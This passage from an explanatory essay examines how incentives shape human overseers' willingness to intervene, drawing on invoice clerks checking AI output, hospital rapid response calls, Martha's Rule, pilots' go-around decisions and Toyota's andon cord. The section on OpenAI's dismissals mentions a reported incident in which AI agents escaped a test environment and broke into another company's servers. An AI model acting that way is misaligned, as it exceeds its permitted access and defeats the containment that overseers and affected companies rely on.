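Each step up the scale makes the clerk look more accurate but costs the company more. The clerk who is right 86% of the time lets 42 of the 50 faulty invoices through. A bonus for accurate interventions has much the same effect as discipline for false alarms, although staff may find it friendlier.

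The override rate fails for a different reason. Very different overseers can have the same rate. A clerk who held 20% of invoices at random would match Ines's rate, but would catch only 10 faults and cost the company 1,980, almost as much as having nobody check. The rate also depends on how good the system is. If the AI improved until only 1% of invoices were faulty, Ines should hold about 4% of all invoices, which is the share Paul holds when 5% are faulty. A manager who knew only that a clerk held 4% could not tell whether the clerk was serving the company well or avoiding telephone calls.

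A low override rate can also lead to an even lower one. Suppose the company assumes that Paul catches every faulty invoice. It will estimate that 2.3% of invoices are faulty, when the true figure is 5%. If it tells Paul this and he believes it, his β rises from 9.5 to about 22, and he catches just under 30% of faulty invoices instead of 45%. The software will then look even better in the next report. This can happen without anyone lying or making threats, and the company may sincerely think the software has improved. Only a check on the invoices that clerks let through can correct the mistake.

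### Paying people to watch a system that rarely fails

As an AI system improves, it becomes harder to get people to watch it closely. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative describes research by Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what they call a human-AI contracting paradox, in which the pay needed to keep people checking carefully rises sharply as errors become rarer. An organization might then rationally give up on oversight, delay adopting the AI or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, even if a better system with a careful overseer would produce the best results.

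Suppose checking an invoice takes a clerk effort worth 0.02, catches 85% of faults and delays no sound invoices. The company cannot see whether the clerk has checked and cannot fine anyone, so it pays a bonus for each invoice that causes no trouble later.

- If 5% of invoices are faulty, checking raises the clerk's chance of the bonus by 4.25 percentage points. The bonus must be at least 0.47 to make checking worthwhile. Since checking saves the company 1.70 per invoice on average, it is glad to pay.
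- If 1% are faulty, checking raises the chance by only 0.85 points, so the bonus must be at least 2.35. Checking now saves the company just 0.34 per invoice, and it stops paying.

The effort is still small compared with the loss it prevents. But a careless clerk would now earn the bonus about 99% of the time, so the company has to pay a very large bonus to make the slightly better odds from being careful worth the effort.

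The result depends on what the employer can observe. In this example, a bonus for each confirmed catch would cost the company far less, because it would rarely have to pay one. But the bonus would also raise the value of a hit and so lower β. A clerk who earned money for catches and lost nothing for false alarms would do best to hold every invoice.

Bastani and Cachon's result covers effort as well as the threshold. A clerk who stops looking loses sensitivity, and adjusting the threshold can't replace the evidence they didn't gather. Rarer faults also raise the best threshold for a clerk who stays alert, so at a fault rate of 1%, even Ines should catch only about 58% of faults. A falling hit rate after an upgrade therefore doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention.

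The Wharton summary recommends paying for oversight explicitly and asking people to judge when to trust the AI rather than check everything. It also favors systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. If nearly all the errors came from foreign suppliers' invoices, a clerk could concentrate on those, and errors would be common enough there to keep checking worthwhile. This approach is less helpful when failures are unpredictable, as the summary says they are in modern AI tools.

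### The dismissals at OpenAI

Discipline can also influence people who were never punished, because they draw conclusions from what happened to their colleagues. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

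The researchers give a different account of their dismissals. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into servers at another company, Hugging Face. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissals had made others less willing to disagree openly about safety.

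The dispute is about raising concerns and sharing information, and neither side describes anyone trying to stop a system. At most, it affects how readily employees escalate doubts. Colleagues who believe the researchers' account will expect trouble for raising any concern, even a well-founded one, while those who believe the company's will expect a penalty only for mishandling information, which they can avoid by using approved channels. OpenAI did not specify how the three had broken its policies, so a cautious employee may find it hard to know what is safe to tell an outside evaluator.

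## Why nurses delay calling for help, and what hospitals changed

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the dismissals at OpenAI made anyone there slower to raise a doubt. Hospitals offer better evidence about escalation, because many have written rules for when a nurse should call for help, and a patient's chart can show afterwards whether a call was due.

### How a rapid response system works

A rapid response team, which many hospitals call a medical emergency team, is a group of critical care staff whom ward staff can call when a patient is getting worse. Patients often show warning signs for hours before their hearts stop, and a general ward cannot watch or treat them as closely as an intensive care unit can. The first team was set up at Liverpool Hospital in Sydney in 1989, according to *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (Difonzo, 2019), a review of 31 studies.

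1. A nurse measures the patient's vital signs, such as pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate and oxygen level. UK hospitals should do this at least every 12 hours.
2. The nurse compares the readings with the hospital's calling criteria. In some hospitals one bad reading is enough, such as a pulse above 130 or more than 30 breaths a minute. Others use an early warning score, which gives points for each abnormal reading and adds them up.
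3. If the patient meets the criteria, the nurse calls the team, either directly or through the hospital switchboard.
4. The team examines the patient, starts treatment and decides whether the patient should move to intensive care.

*Successful implementation of a medical emergency team* reports that staff at one teaching hospital made 5,763 calls in just over two years, with a median response time of one minute. After a call, about 82% of the patients stayed on their ward, and about 2% went to critical care.

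A nurse's call for help is an escalation. A miss occurs when a patient needs the team and does not get it in time, and a false alarm is a call for a patient the ward could have managed alone. If a patient stays on the ward after a call, the call may still have been needed, because the team may have treated the patient at the bedside.

Nurses deciding whether to call for help are in much the same position as people who oversee AI systems. Most patients are stable at any moment, and the readings are often ambiguous. A call takes specialists away from other work and may make colleagues think the caller could not cope. But patients can tell nurses that something feels wrong, and nurses have written criteria for when to call. If a nurse misses a warning sign, the patient may also have a cardiac arrest on the nurse's own ward within hours, whereas a duplicate payment can go unnoticed for a year.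 We expect these differences to make nurses quicker to call. If they still hesitate, overseers whose misses stay hidden probably hesitate more.

### Staff who were worried and did not call

In 2007, Southern Health, which ran four teaching hospitals in Melbourne, identified 11 cases in which patients suffered serious harm after staff failed to call the team. The hospitals had a well-established policy, and internal reviews found no obvious fault in staff training, motivation or understanding of the patients' conditions. *What stops hospital clinical staff from following protocols?* (Shearer, Marshall and colleagues, 2012) investigated other possible explanations for the failures.

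They first looked at how often staff failed to call. On one morning in April 2009, they reviewed the charts of all 570 adult inpatients outside areas such as intensive care and the emergency department. In the previous 24 hours, 23 patients (4%) had met the calling criteria, and staff had not called the team for 10 of them.

Over the following weeks, the researchers looked for patients who had a cardiac arrest, went to intensive care unexpectedly or died after meeting the criteria for at least four hours without a call. They found 31 and interviewed 91 staff who had been involved (43 ward nurses, 30 doctors and 18 intensive care staff). Sixty-three of the 91 (69%) had recognized that the patient met the criteria, and 69 (76%) had been "quite" or "very" concerned. The interviews and the chart survey covered different patients, although the paper's abstract reports them together.

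Most staff knew that the patient qualified for a call and were worried. Their threshold for calling therefore seems to explain the delay better than a failure to spot deterioration does.

But the study was small, and its design favors that conclusion. It could include only patients whose charts already showed abnormal readings, so it would have missed anyone whose vital signs nobody measured. The researchers used 91 interviews, about three for each patient, and 58 came from a single hospital. By the time of the interviews, staff also knew that the patient had collapsed or died, which may have affected how worried they remembered being. Because the researchers interviewed nobody about similar patients who recovered, the false alarm rate, and therefore d′, can't be calculated from their results.

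The reasons for the high threshold are less clear from the interviews. Of the 83 people who gave usable answers, 45 said the situation seemed under control on the ward, which was the most common explanation. Another 25 said the intensive care team already knew about the patient but had no bed. When asked how colleagues would see them if they called, 11 expected a negative or hostile response from nurses, and 22 expected one from doctors. About 40% said they felt they should manage the patient themselves. That feeling may also be a concern for reputation, though a milder one than fear of a reprimand.

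Staff had some reason to think they had things under control. Only one of the 23 patients in the chart survey had a serious adverse event, and that patient was among the 10 for whom staff had not called. If one in ten such patients suffers serious harm that the team could have prevented, calling for all of them is worthwhile as long as the harm is more than nine times as bad as an unnecessary visit, and a hospital would almost certainly say that it is. But a nurse who has seen nine patients recover without the team may reasonably question the need to call, and Shearer and colleagues suggest that this is why staff take years to accept such a system. The one-in-ten figure is based on a single patient, so the true rate could be very different.

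Paul, the clerk in the invoice example, would have made the same decisions whether he feared complaints or just thought faults were rare, so his decisions alone don't show his reason. The same is true of the Melbourne staff, but their answers suggest that optimism about the patient mattered more than fear of colleagues.

### When nobody takes the reading

Elsewhere, the failure often comes before anyone has to decide whether to call. *Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems* separates failures of detection, recording and action, and there is plenty of evidence for the first two. In one study that Difonzo reviewed, at least one vital sign was missing from the records of 77% of patients who had adverse events. Most of the studies that looked at breathing rate found that staff recorded it only 14–17% of the time. *Barriers and facilitating factors related to use of early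 warning score* reports that staff at a Danish hospital fully followed the protocol in only 12 of 144 cases that ended in a serious adverse event, and took readings late in 81%.

Better monitoring does not necessarily lead to more calls. Another study in Difonzo's review compared ordinary wards with wards that monitored patients automatically. Automatic monitoring raised the documentation of vital signs from 74% to 96%, but failures to call despite a documented warning sign were also more common, at 81% compared with 53%. Staff may have had the information and still held back. But researchers can count a failure only if the warning sign is on record, so wards with better records will appear to have more failures even if their staff behave no differently.

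### The reasons staff give

*Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate* (O'Neill, Clyne and colleagues, 2021) combined 18 studies from seven countries, in which researchers interviewed or observed 599 people. Seven studies reported fear of being reprimanded by the team or looking stupid in front of colleagues. Eight reported unprofessional behavior by the team. At one American hospital, nurses described responders who asked, "Why did you call?" and told them the call wasn't necessary. Nurses who were treated this way did not want to call again. Responders who react like this punish nurses for false alarms, and can also punish them for justified calls if the responders are wrong or in a bad mood.

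Eight studies described problems with hierarchy. Some ward doctors saw the patient as theirs and thought a nurse who called the team had gone over their heads.

For *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf* (2025), Fitzgerald, Sears and colleagues interviewed six nurses on general medicine wards at an Ontario teaching hospital. The nurses usually asked a trusted colleague first, then contacted the patient's own doctors, starting with the most junior. If the doctors said they had the situation under control, calling the rapid response team meant challenging their judgment. One nurse wondered, "am I going behind your back here". Another said calling would mean claiming that a nurse's skills were better than a physician's assessment. The nurses also disliked having the call announced over the hospital's loudspeakers. At night, when fewer doctors were around to consult, some nurses skipped them and called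 the team directly.

Surveys suggest that the custom of calling the ward doctor first is more widespread than fear. In a survey of Canadian nurses that Difonzo reviewed, 76% said they would alert the responsible physician before calling the team, while 15% feared criticism. In another, 72% would call the ward doctor first. Even when a nurse follows the custom without anxiety, it delays the call and can turn the nurse's private doubt into an open disagreement with the doctor.

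Junior doctors can also be reluctant to call their seniors. Rihari-Thomas, DiGiacomo and colleagues (2017), in *Clinician Perspectives of Barriers to Effective Implementation of a Rapid Response System*, held focus groups with 34 doctors and nurses at an Australian hospital where the patient's own medical team answered most urgent calls. The hospital chose this arrangement to spread the work and to let doctors learn from managing deteriorating patients. Nurses there thought that struggling junior doctors put off calling for critical care for fear of looking inept. At night, the junior doctors also worried about angering senior specialists by disturbing them unnecessarily. Experienced nurses would insist until the doctor called, but less experienced nurses found this difficult.

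Nurses also delay for reasons unrelated to their colleagues' opinions. In O'Neill and colleagues' synthesis, eight studies mentioned staff shortages, which leave nurses less time to take readings and deal with a call. Four mentioned unclear policies, and six found that staff did not know the policy well. Some staff were too confident that they could manage the patient, while others doubted their ability to recognize deterioration. Overconfidence raises the threshold for calling. Inexperience can also lower a nurse's sensitivity to signs of deterioration, and a nurse who realizes this may want stronger evidence before calling.

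The Ontario nurses were also confused about the procedure, unsure whether to phone the team or ask the switchboard to announce a call. One wanted only a consultation, but the operator insisted on a hospital-wide emergency alert. Some team members welcomed requests for help with intravenous lines, while others told nurses not to call for that. Nurses also held back when they knew the team was busy with another patient. Their concern reflected a real burden on the hospital, although they often could not tell whether the earlier call had ended.

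These studies show which reasons people mention but don't measure how many calls each reason prevents. In the Ontario study, Fitzgerald conducted the interviews and also worked on the hospital's rapid response team. Three of the six nurses knew this and may have softened any complaints about the team.

### What a late call costs the patient

Boniatti, Azzolini and colleagues (2013), in *Delayed Medical Emergency Team Calls and Associated Outcomes*, followed 1,148 patients reviewed by the emergency team at a hospital in Porto Alegre, Brazil. Staff called the team late for 246 patients (21.4%). Within 30 days of the team's review, 61.8% of those patients had died, compared with 41.9% of patients for whom staff called on time. When staff called late, it was usually for the same warning sign they had initially passed over.

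Calls came late for 29% of patients when a doctor called the team and for 18% when someone else did, so nurses were not the slowest to call. Doctors may have been more confident that they could manage alone, or nurses may have contacted the doctor first, so that the delay had begun before the doctor arrived.

The difference in deaths does not show how many lives earlier calls would have saved, because the two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, staff may hesitate to call for very frail patients, who are more likely to die however quickly the team comes. Delays are also more common at night, when wards have fewer staff. Boniatti and colleagues still found higher mortality after adjusting for other factors, but they could adjust only for what the hospital measured.

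A less obvious problem is that the study includes only patients the team eventually saw. Suppose the team made no difference to anyone's survival, and 42 of every 100 patients who met the criteria would die. If staff called immediately for all 100, mortality among the patients the team saw would be 42%. If staff waited instead, and 32 patients recovered without a call, the team would see the other 68. The same 42 would die, but mortality among the patients seen would be 62%. The difference between these rates is almost exactly the gap in Porto Alegre, even though waiting harmed nobody in this example.

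The selection can also make delay look safer than it is, because patients who die before anyone calls the team don't appear in the figures. The published totals don't show whether this effect or the opposite one was larger.

Larger studies found a similar pattern to Boniatti and colleagues. *Delayed emergency team calls and associated hospital mortality* used data from MERIT, a trial of these teams in 23 hospitals. The odds of death were 79% higher when the call came more than 15 minutes after staff had documented the warning sign. *The critical role of timely medical emergency team activation* (Bachmann, Michimura and colleagues, 2025) found that the odds of death within 30 days at a Swiss university hospital rose by 3% with each hour of delay. Both studies adjusted for other differences between patients, but they looked at patients who eventually got a call. The longer the wait, the more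 patients would have recovered without a call and been left out of the figures.

Researchers don't have a standard definition of a late call either, as Xu, Dobson and colleagues (2018) note in *Evaluating the effect of delayed activation of rapid response teams*. The studies in Difonzo's review used cutoffs from 15 minutes to 24 hours. Delay probably harms patients who are deteriorating quickly, but we can't tell from these studies how much.

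### Fixed criteria

Written criteria are meant to spare the nurse from deciding whether to call for help. In signal detection terms, the hospital chooses the cut-off, and the nurse only has to check whether the patient has crossed it. The criteria also give the nurse some protection, because a doctor who resents the call has to dispute the protocol. O'Neill and colleagues found that staff valued this "license to escalate". Kentucky's judges gained similar protection when the legislature recommended lenient bail.

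In the MERIT trial, staff often failed to make an emergency call even when a patient's readings met the criteria for one. Twelve hospitals were assigned to introduce a rapid response system and 11 to continue without one for six months. According to Shearer and colleagues, staff in the hospitals without the system failed to call before 44% of 246 cardiac arrests, even though the patients met the criteria. In the hospitals with the system, the same failure preceded 30% of 250 arrests, or about 75. Staff did worse before admissions to intensive care. Difonzo reports that they did not call the team for 70% of the patients who met the criteria.

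The trial found no clear benefit from introducing the teams, perhaps partly because staff did not always call them. A later analysis of the same data found fewer cardiac arrests and deaths where staff called more often. But the researchers did not assign hospitals to call more or less, so the hospitals that called most may also have been better in other ways.

Staff seem to follow the criteria more closely the longer a system has been in place. In one study from Difonzo's review, 22% of calls came late five years after the system began, compared with 40% in an earlier group. In Melbourne, Dandenong Hospital had used the system for 13 years and Clayton for three, and missed calls were less than half as common at Dandenong. But Clayton also had more specialist units, so its patients may have been harder to manage.

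Scheduling the readings also helps. In a Dutch study, nurses on some wards had to take them three times a day, and they followed that schedule for 68% of measurements, versus 4% on the comparison wards. They also calculated the early warning score far more often and called the team more reliably. A schedule mainly improves detection, so a hospital whose nurses rarely count breaths should probably start with one.

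Fixed criteria work badly for patients whose usual readings fall outside the normal range. People with chronic lung disease may trigger the system constantly, and staff then either make many needless calls or learn to ignore the score. Hospitals can adjust the limits for individual patients, but staff in one study reviewed by O'Neill and colleagues said doctors rarely did so. Some doctors also complained that nurses used the score to hand over responsibility, treating the matter as finished once they had called. Shearer and colleagues doubted that making calls mandatory or redesigning the charts would help much in Melbourne, where most of the staff they interviewed already knew that the patient met the criteria.

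### Calls on worry alone

Many hospitals also let staff call the team simply because they are worried. Southern Health listed "concerned" as a criterion alongside pulse and blood pressure. This is meant to catch signs that the readings miss, such as a patient who seems confused in a way that is hard to describe. If the worry is well founded, the criterion helps hospitals identify more patients who are deteriorating, and nurses don't need a number to justify the call.

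Staff do use the criterion. Silva, Saraiva and colleagues (2016), in *Medical Emergency Team*, found that concern was one of the reasons for 121 of 389 calls to inpatients (31%) at a Portuguese hospital. That count does not show how often the concern proved right.

Many nurses are reluctant to call the team just because they are worried about a patient, though. In the two surveys that covered this, 56% and 48% of nurses said they would call. The first survey specified that the patient's vital signs were normal. One Australian nurse told researchers that the worry criterion was on the cards staff carried, but that nurses were still frightened of being told off for wasting the team's time.

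Reputation can affect the use of the worry criterion more than any other. A nurse who calls about a pulse of 135 can point to the chart if the patient turns out to be fine, but a nurse who calls out of worry can point only to their own judgment. A hospital that adds the criterion without changing how the team responds may find that only confident, senior nurses use it. One of the Ontario nurses said it had taken years to gain the confidence to call against a doctor's wishes.

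### Rules against criticizing the caller

Some responders deter future calls by complaining about the current one, so hospitals can tell them not to complain. The best evidence for this is what callers remember. The nurses Fitzgerald and colleagues interviewed had mostly had good experiences with the team, and they said these made the next call easier. One recalled team members saying it was fine to have called. O'Neill and colleagues' synthesis includes an American hospital where doctors had shouted at nurses for calling when the team was new, but a nurse said the doctors had since become more receptive.

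None of these studies compared hospitals that had such a rule with hospitals that didn't. Rihari-Thomas and colleagues observe that fear of retribution persists even though hospital safety programs routinely promise not to blame people. A rule can forbid responders to complain in front of the patient, but it can't stop them from sighing or stop a doctor from privately concluding that the nurse panics easily. It does even less to relieve nurses' self-doubt. One Ontario nurse described leaving the room after an unnecessary call "questioning my own skills and knowledge".

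Teams also need to tell wards which calls are useful. Another nurse wanted a refresher on what was appropriate, but worried that a list of inappropriate calls would discourage people from calling. To give guidance without discouraging calls, hospitals could thank the caller at the bedside and discuss patterns of calls later with the whole ward. The confusion over intravenous lines suggests that giving no guidance is not a good alternative, because nurses then learn the limits from whichever team member gets irritated by a call.

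### Martha's Rule

Martha Mills, aged 13, died of sepsis in 2021 after injuring her pancreas in a fall from her bicycle. Hospital staff had not acted on her family's concerns that she was getting worse. A coroner ruled in 2022 that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. Her parents campaigned for the scheme now called Martha's Rule, which England's National Health Service (NHS) began introducing at 143 pilot sites in May 2024.

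Under Martha's Rule, staff must ask patients and families at least once a day, in a structured way, how the patient is doing. Patients and families can call a dedicated number for an urgent review if they think the patient is getting worse and staff are not responding. Staff can also ask a different team for a review.

NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha's Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) gives figures for September 2024 to February 2026. In the table, the row for patients, families and carers is the total minus the calls from staff.

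| Caller | Calls | Calls that helped identify acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital staff | 1,781 | 1,080 (61%) |
| Patients, families and carers | 10,520 | 2,967 (28%) |
| All | 12,301 | 4,047 (33%) |

Staff who called were right about deterioration more than twice as often as families who called, but this does not show that staff were better at deciding when to call. Like Paul, they may have acted only on the clearest cases, and nobody knows how many deteriorating patients either group failed to call about.

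The families' calls still helped identify nearly three times as many deteriorating patients as the calls from staff. Of the other calls, across all callers, 2,951 led staff to deal with clinical problems such as late medication or tests, and 3,054 helped with communication or plans for discharge. A hospital that classed every call without acute deterioration as a false alarm would overstate the scheme's burden.

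Families may worry about annoying the people caring for their relative, but unlike staff, they don't have to work with the doctor the next day or protect a professional reputation. Nurses can use the helpline to get around a doctor who has refused to act. Martha's parents described its use by staff as evidence that hierarchy and some doctors' resistance to challenge affect care every day. That is a reasonable reading of 1,781 calls, although some may have come from wards that were too busy to respond.

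Calls have continued to rise. NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) reports a total of 13,481 by the end of March, 72% of them through the route for families and carers. Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports more than 19,000 by the end of July, including 1,678 in July itself, the most in any month. The roughly 220 hospital sites averaged fewer than eight calls each that month, so families have not overwhelmed the teams.

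The number of lives the scheme has saved is less certain. In the first 18 months, 2,310 patients had their treatment changed after a call, and 524 of them moved to a higher level of care. NHS England calls those transfers potentially life-saving. But some of the patients would have moved anyway, perhaps a few hours later, and there is no comparison group to show how many. A three-year national research program that began in July 2026 may provide a better estimate.

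The scheme also depends on people knowing about it. In a September 2025 survey of 2,047 people, 32% had heard of Martha's Rule, and people with higher education were four times more likely to know of it. An interim evaluation of three hospitals found barriers for patients who were isolated, cognitively impaired or had difficulty with the language. These patients may need an advocate most. The NHS plans to extend the scheme to all accident and emergency departments by March 2028. A pilot in seven hospital trusts produced 69 calls in about six months and needed no extra clinical staff.

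### Nurses who screen alerts from a distance

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, moved part of the decision to call for help away from the ward. Its software calculated each patient's risk of deterioration from the electronic record, and nurses at a remote center reviewed the high scores before contacting a rapid response nurse at the hospital. Kaiser introduced the program in stages at 19 of its hospitals, and Gabriel Escobar and colleagues reported the results in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2020. After adjusting for other differences, they found that patients whose scores reached the alert level were 16% less likely to die within 30 days where the program was running than where it had not yet begun.

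The arrangement removes several of the reasons ward nurses give for hesitating to call. Remote nurses contact hospitals about alerts as a routine part of their job, so a call doesn't suggest that they failed to cope. They don't work beside the patient's doctor, and they can filter out weak alerts before those alerts interrupt anyone on the ward. But Kaiser Permanente introduced the software, the screening and a standard response together, and it did not randomize the order in which hospitals adopted them. The lower mortality could have come from earlier detection, a lower threshold for calling or better treatment once the team arrived.

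Remote nurses still have to decide which alerts to pass on. If their manager judged them by the share of those alerts that proved justified, they would have the same reason as Paul to wait for stronger evidence.

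## Operators who can stop, take over or override a machine

Pilots, assembly workers and the test drivers of automated cars can stop or take over the machine themselves, often within seconds, whereas a nurse who calls a rapid response team hands the problem to other people. Shop managers can replace the orders or prices that software recommends.

An employer's incentives can change operators' threshold for intervening, the care they take, or both. To tell the two effects apart, we need both the hit rate and the false alarm rate, but most of the evidence from these jobs includes only one.

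### Pilots who land when the rules say to go around

Airlines set limits on an aircraft's speed, rate of descent and flight path as it comes in to land, and specify the position of its flaps and landing gear. The aircraft must meet these requirements by a certain height, often 1,000 or 500 feet above the airport. If it does not, the approach is unstable, and company policy usually requires the crew to go around, which means climbing away and trying again.

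Flight crews rarely abandon unstable landing approaches. In 2011 the Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, began a project to find out why. Its final report, *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), puts the share of unstable approaches that crews abandon at about 3%. *Approach and Landing Go-Around (ALG) Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team (JSAIT)* (2022), a report from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, an American government and industry group, gives the same figure. Out of every 1,000 approaches, about 30 are unstable, and crews abandon about one of those.

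The American group found that crews abandoned the landing 16% of the time when an approach was "egregiously" unstable. So pilots do respond to stronger evidence, but they want a great deal of it. The job itself evidently doesn't require so high a threshold, since the group also found large differences between airlines, and a couple of airlines told Blajev and Curtis that their crews followed the policy nearly every time.

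Whether the threshold is too high depends partly on what counts as a fault. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority warned in August 2026 that more crews were landing from unstable approaches, and said this made a later mishap, such as a hard landing, 80 to 100 times more likely (AIN, *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome*, 2026). But a large multiple of a very small risk may still be small, and going around is also dangerous. Blajev and Curtis report that one in ten go-around reports records a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. They conclude that crews should go around only when continuing is riskier, and that some policies are stricter. Pilots they surveyed thought they could safely correct their speed down to about 500 feet.

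Pilots also seldom learn that continuing was a mistake, because most of these landings are uneventful. The British regulator calls the practice "insidious" for this reason.

### Does company support explain it?

Blajev and Curtis report a survey of 2,340 pilots from around the world, who each described a recent approach that had become unstable. Over the previous five years, some had always gone around (abandoned the landing) in such cases, and others had always landed. Pilots who had done both were randomly assigned to recall one or the other. Their answers give the fairest comparison, because random assignment should make the two groups similar.

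| Answers from pilots who had done both | Recalled going around | Recalled landing |
|---|---|---|
| Expected the company to support a go-around (1–6) | 5.06 | 4.95 |
| Said the company reprimands pilots for going around | 7% | 4% |
| Said the company reprimands pilots for unstable approaches | 50% | 45% |
| Felt pressure to land from peers or the profession (1–4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| Judged the instability risky or unmanageable (1–6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |

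The differences in the first three rows could easily be chance. Pilots who landed expected almost as much support for a go-around as those who went around, and hardly anyone feared a reprimand for it. Blajev and Curtis list lower company support among their findings about pilots who land, but that difference is clear only when they include pilots who had only landed or only gone around. Those two groups may differ in many ways, including where they work.

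Pilots who landed perceived much less risk than those who abandoned the approach, while peer pressure differed only a little between the two groups. The pilots who landed may have misjudged the danger, or remembered it as milder because nothing went wrong. They may also have been right that the danger was lower, since the approaches that pilots recalled abandoning more often involved wind shear (20% against 13%) and contaminated runways (12% against 6%).

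The study randomly assigned which event each pilot described, but not how the employer behaved, so it can't show what more support would do. The two groups also made up 16% and 36% of the sample, a split that a coin toss would almost never produce. The researchers may have made the groups unequal on purpose, or more pilots may have given up on one version of the survey, in which case the groups may be less similar than random assignment would make them.

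What a colleague says seems to matter more to pilots than what the company says. Pilots who went around (abandoned the approach) were about four times as likely as those who didn't to recall someone prompting the crew to do so (56% against 13%). Speaking up may change decisions, or people may speak up when an approach already looks bad enough to abandon.

### Policies that promise no blame

Blajev and Curtis recommend that every airline have a no-fault go-around policy, which protects crews from punishment for abandoning a landing. Smith (2018), in *Go Around Decision-Making & Execution Project*, an update on the same work, presents such a policy as a change in incentives. Crews have less to lose from an unnecessary go-around, so they should go around on weaker evidence.

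The survey suggests that the effect would be small at most airlines, because few pilots expect punishment for going around. The incentive not to continue an unstable approach is weaker. No more than half of any group said their company reprimands pilots for unstable approaches, and Smith lists "little disincentive for non compliance" among the main findings.

Airline managers can hardly discourage landings that break go-around policy if they don't know about them. Of 128 managers who answered a parallel survey, 55% did not know how often their own crews followed the policy. Those who estimated the industry's compliance rate guessed 20% on average, nearly seven times the true rate. Many airlines' flight data programs also flag an approach only when it breaks more than one limit, although the written policy usually requires a go-around after one.

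A promise not to blame pilots for abandoning a landing doesn't help when they think the approach is fine. In February 2025 an Alliance Airlines jet with 49 passengers came in to Darwin, Australia, too high and too fast. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *E190 continued unstable approach into Darwin* (2025) found that the crew wrongly believed they could continue to 500 feet because they could now see outside. At 500 feet they wrongly judged the approach stable, and they had not noticed that the flaps were in the wrong position. They corrected the flaps and landed safely. The airline rewrote its procedures, which had been unclear. Although its non-punitive go-around policy had not been the problem, it also reminded crews of that policy.

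Airlines that have improved changed several things at once. Air Canada's *Stabilized Approach, Landing and Go-Around (SALGA)* describes new cockpit procedures and a new rule that makes 500 feet the goal for being stable and 200 feet the hard limit. The airline reports 74% fewer landings from unstable approaches, though the rates it lists, 1.10 before and 0.36 after, give a 67% fall. Crews now have another 300 feet to correct the approach, and some landings that used to break the policy no longer do, so the fall does not show that pilots became more willing to go around.

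A director at Porter Airlines says the airline doubled go-arounds from unstable approaches while reducing unnecessary ones. A lower threshold for going around would by itself raise both hits and false alarms, so if the claim is true, crews must have become better at recognizing when a go-around was needed, or the airline must have set more sensible criteria for one. The claim comes from a flyer by Presage Group, the consultancy that ran the foundation's surveys and sells this kind of help, and the flyer gives no figures.

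The British regulator's notice leaves the captain free to land, but says that continuing an unstable approach should rest on "a specific, identifiable hazard" that makes going around more dangerous. Schedule pressure and discomfort with going around don't count. A captain who continues an unstable approach now has to explain why, much as Kentucky's judges had to give a reason for demanding money bail. The notice is too recent for anyone to know whether this works.

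### Factory workers and the stop cord

Toyota's assembly workers can pull the andon cord when they see a problem, usually without stopping the line. A light on an overhead board shows the team leader which station has called, and music plays. The leader arrives within seconds and helps while the car keeps moving toward a fixed point. The line stops there only if they have not dealt with the problem (Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026)). A visitor to one of Toyota's plants in Japan, writing on Lean Blog (2012), counted about one team leader for every eight workers and found that leaders resolved most calls before the line stopped.

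When a worker pulls the cord, it alerts the leader, and the line stops only if nobody resolves the problem in time. A false alarm takes a few seconds of the leader's attention, whereas a missed fault may travel down the line and end up behind a panel that someone has to remove.

When false alarms cost little to resolve, a rate of them that looks absurd can be right for everyone. In the invoice example, Ines, the clerk whose manager judges her by the company's own costs, does best to hold 16.5% of sound invoices when each one costs 2. If a colleague could settle most of her doubts on the spot, cutting that cost to 0.2, her β would fall from 0.95 to 0.095, and she should then query 57% of the sound invoices. She would catch 49 of the 50 faulty ones instead of 42, and the cost of errors would drop from 618 to about 138, though the company would have to pay the colleague.

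In 2007 the BBC reported that workers pulled the cord 2,000 times a week at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, and twice a week at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan. The BBC attributed the difference to "generations of mistrust" between workers and managers at Ford.

According to Lean Blog's *Did Ford's Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?* (2026), Ford had worked with former Georgetown staff for a couple of years before the plant opened and had created a team leader role so that someone could respond when workers pulled the cord. If the BBC's figure is right, the cord and the new role were not enough to get workers to pull it.

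The two figures are raw counts, not adjusted for the number of workers, cars or faults. No plausible difference in size explains a ratio of a thousand to one, so the most likely explanation is a much higher threshold at Dearborn. But Ford's workers may have dealt with some problems in other ways, such as calling out to a neighbor or leaving the repair to inspectors at the end of the line. Nobody published how many faults workers at either plant noticed and let pass, so the counts don't give a hit rate or a d′, or show whether Toyota's workers also looked harder for faults.

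A better test would follow the same workers from one employer to another, and something close to that happened in Fremont, California. General Motors closed its plant there in 1982 and reopened it two years later as a joint venture with Toyota, which ran the plant and rehired most of the old workforce. John Shook, who helped Toyota set up the venture, wrote in *How to Change a Culture* (2010) that the plant's quality went from General Motors' worst to its best within a year. He gives much of the credit to the cord and to the help that came when someone pulled it. The improvement makes it hard to blame the workers' character for the earlier results, but it doesn't show how much the cord contributed, because Toyota also changed the training, the design of the jobs and the treatment of staff.

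### Test drivers and a published count

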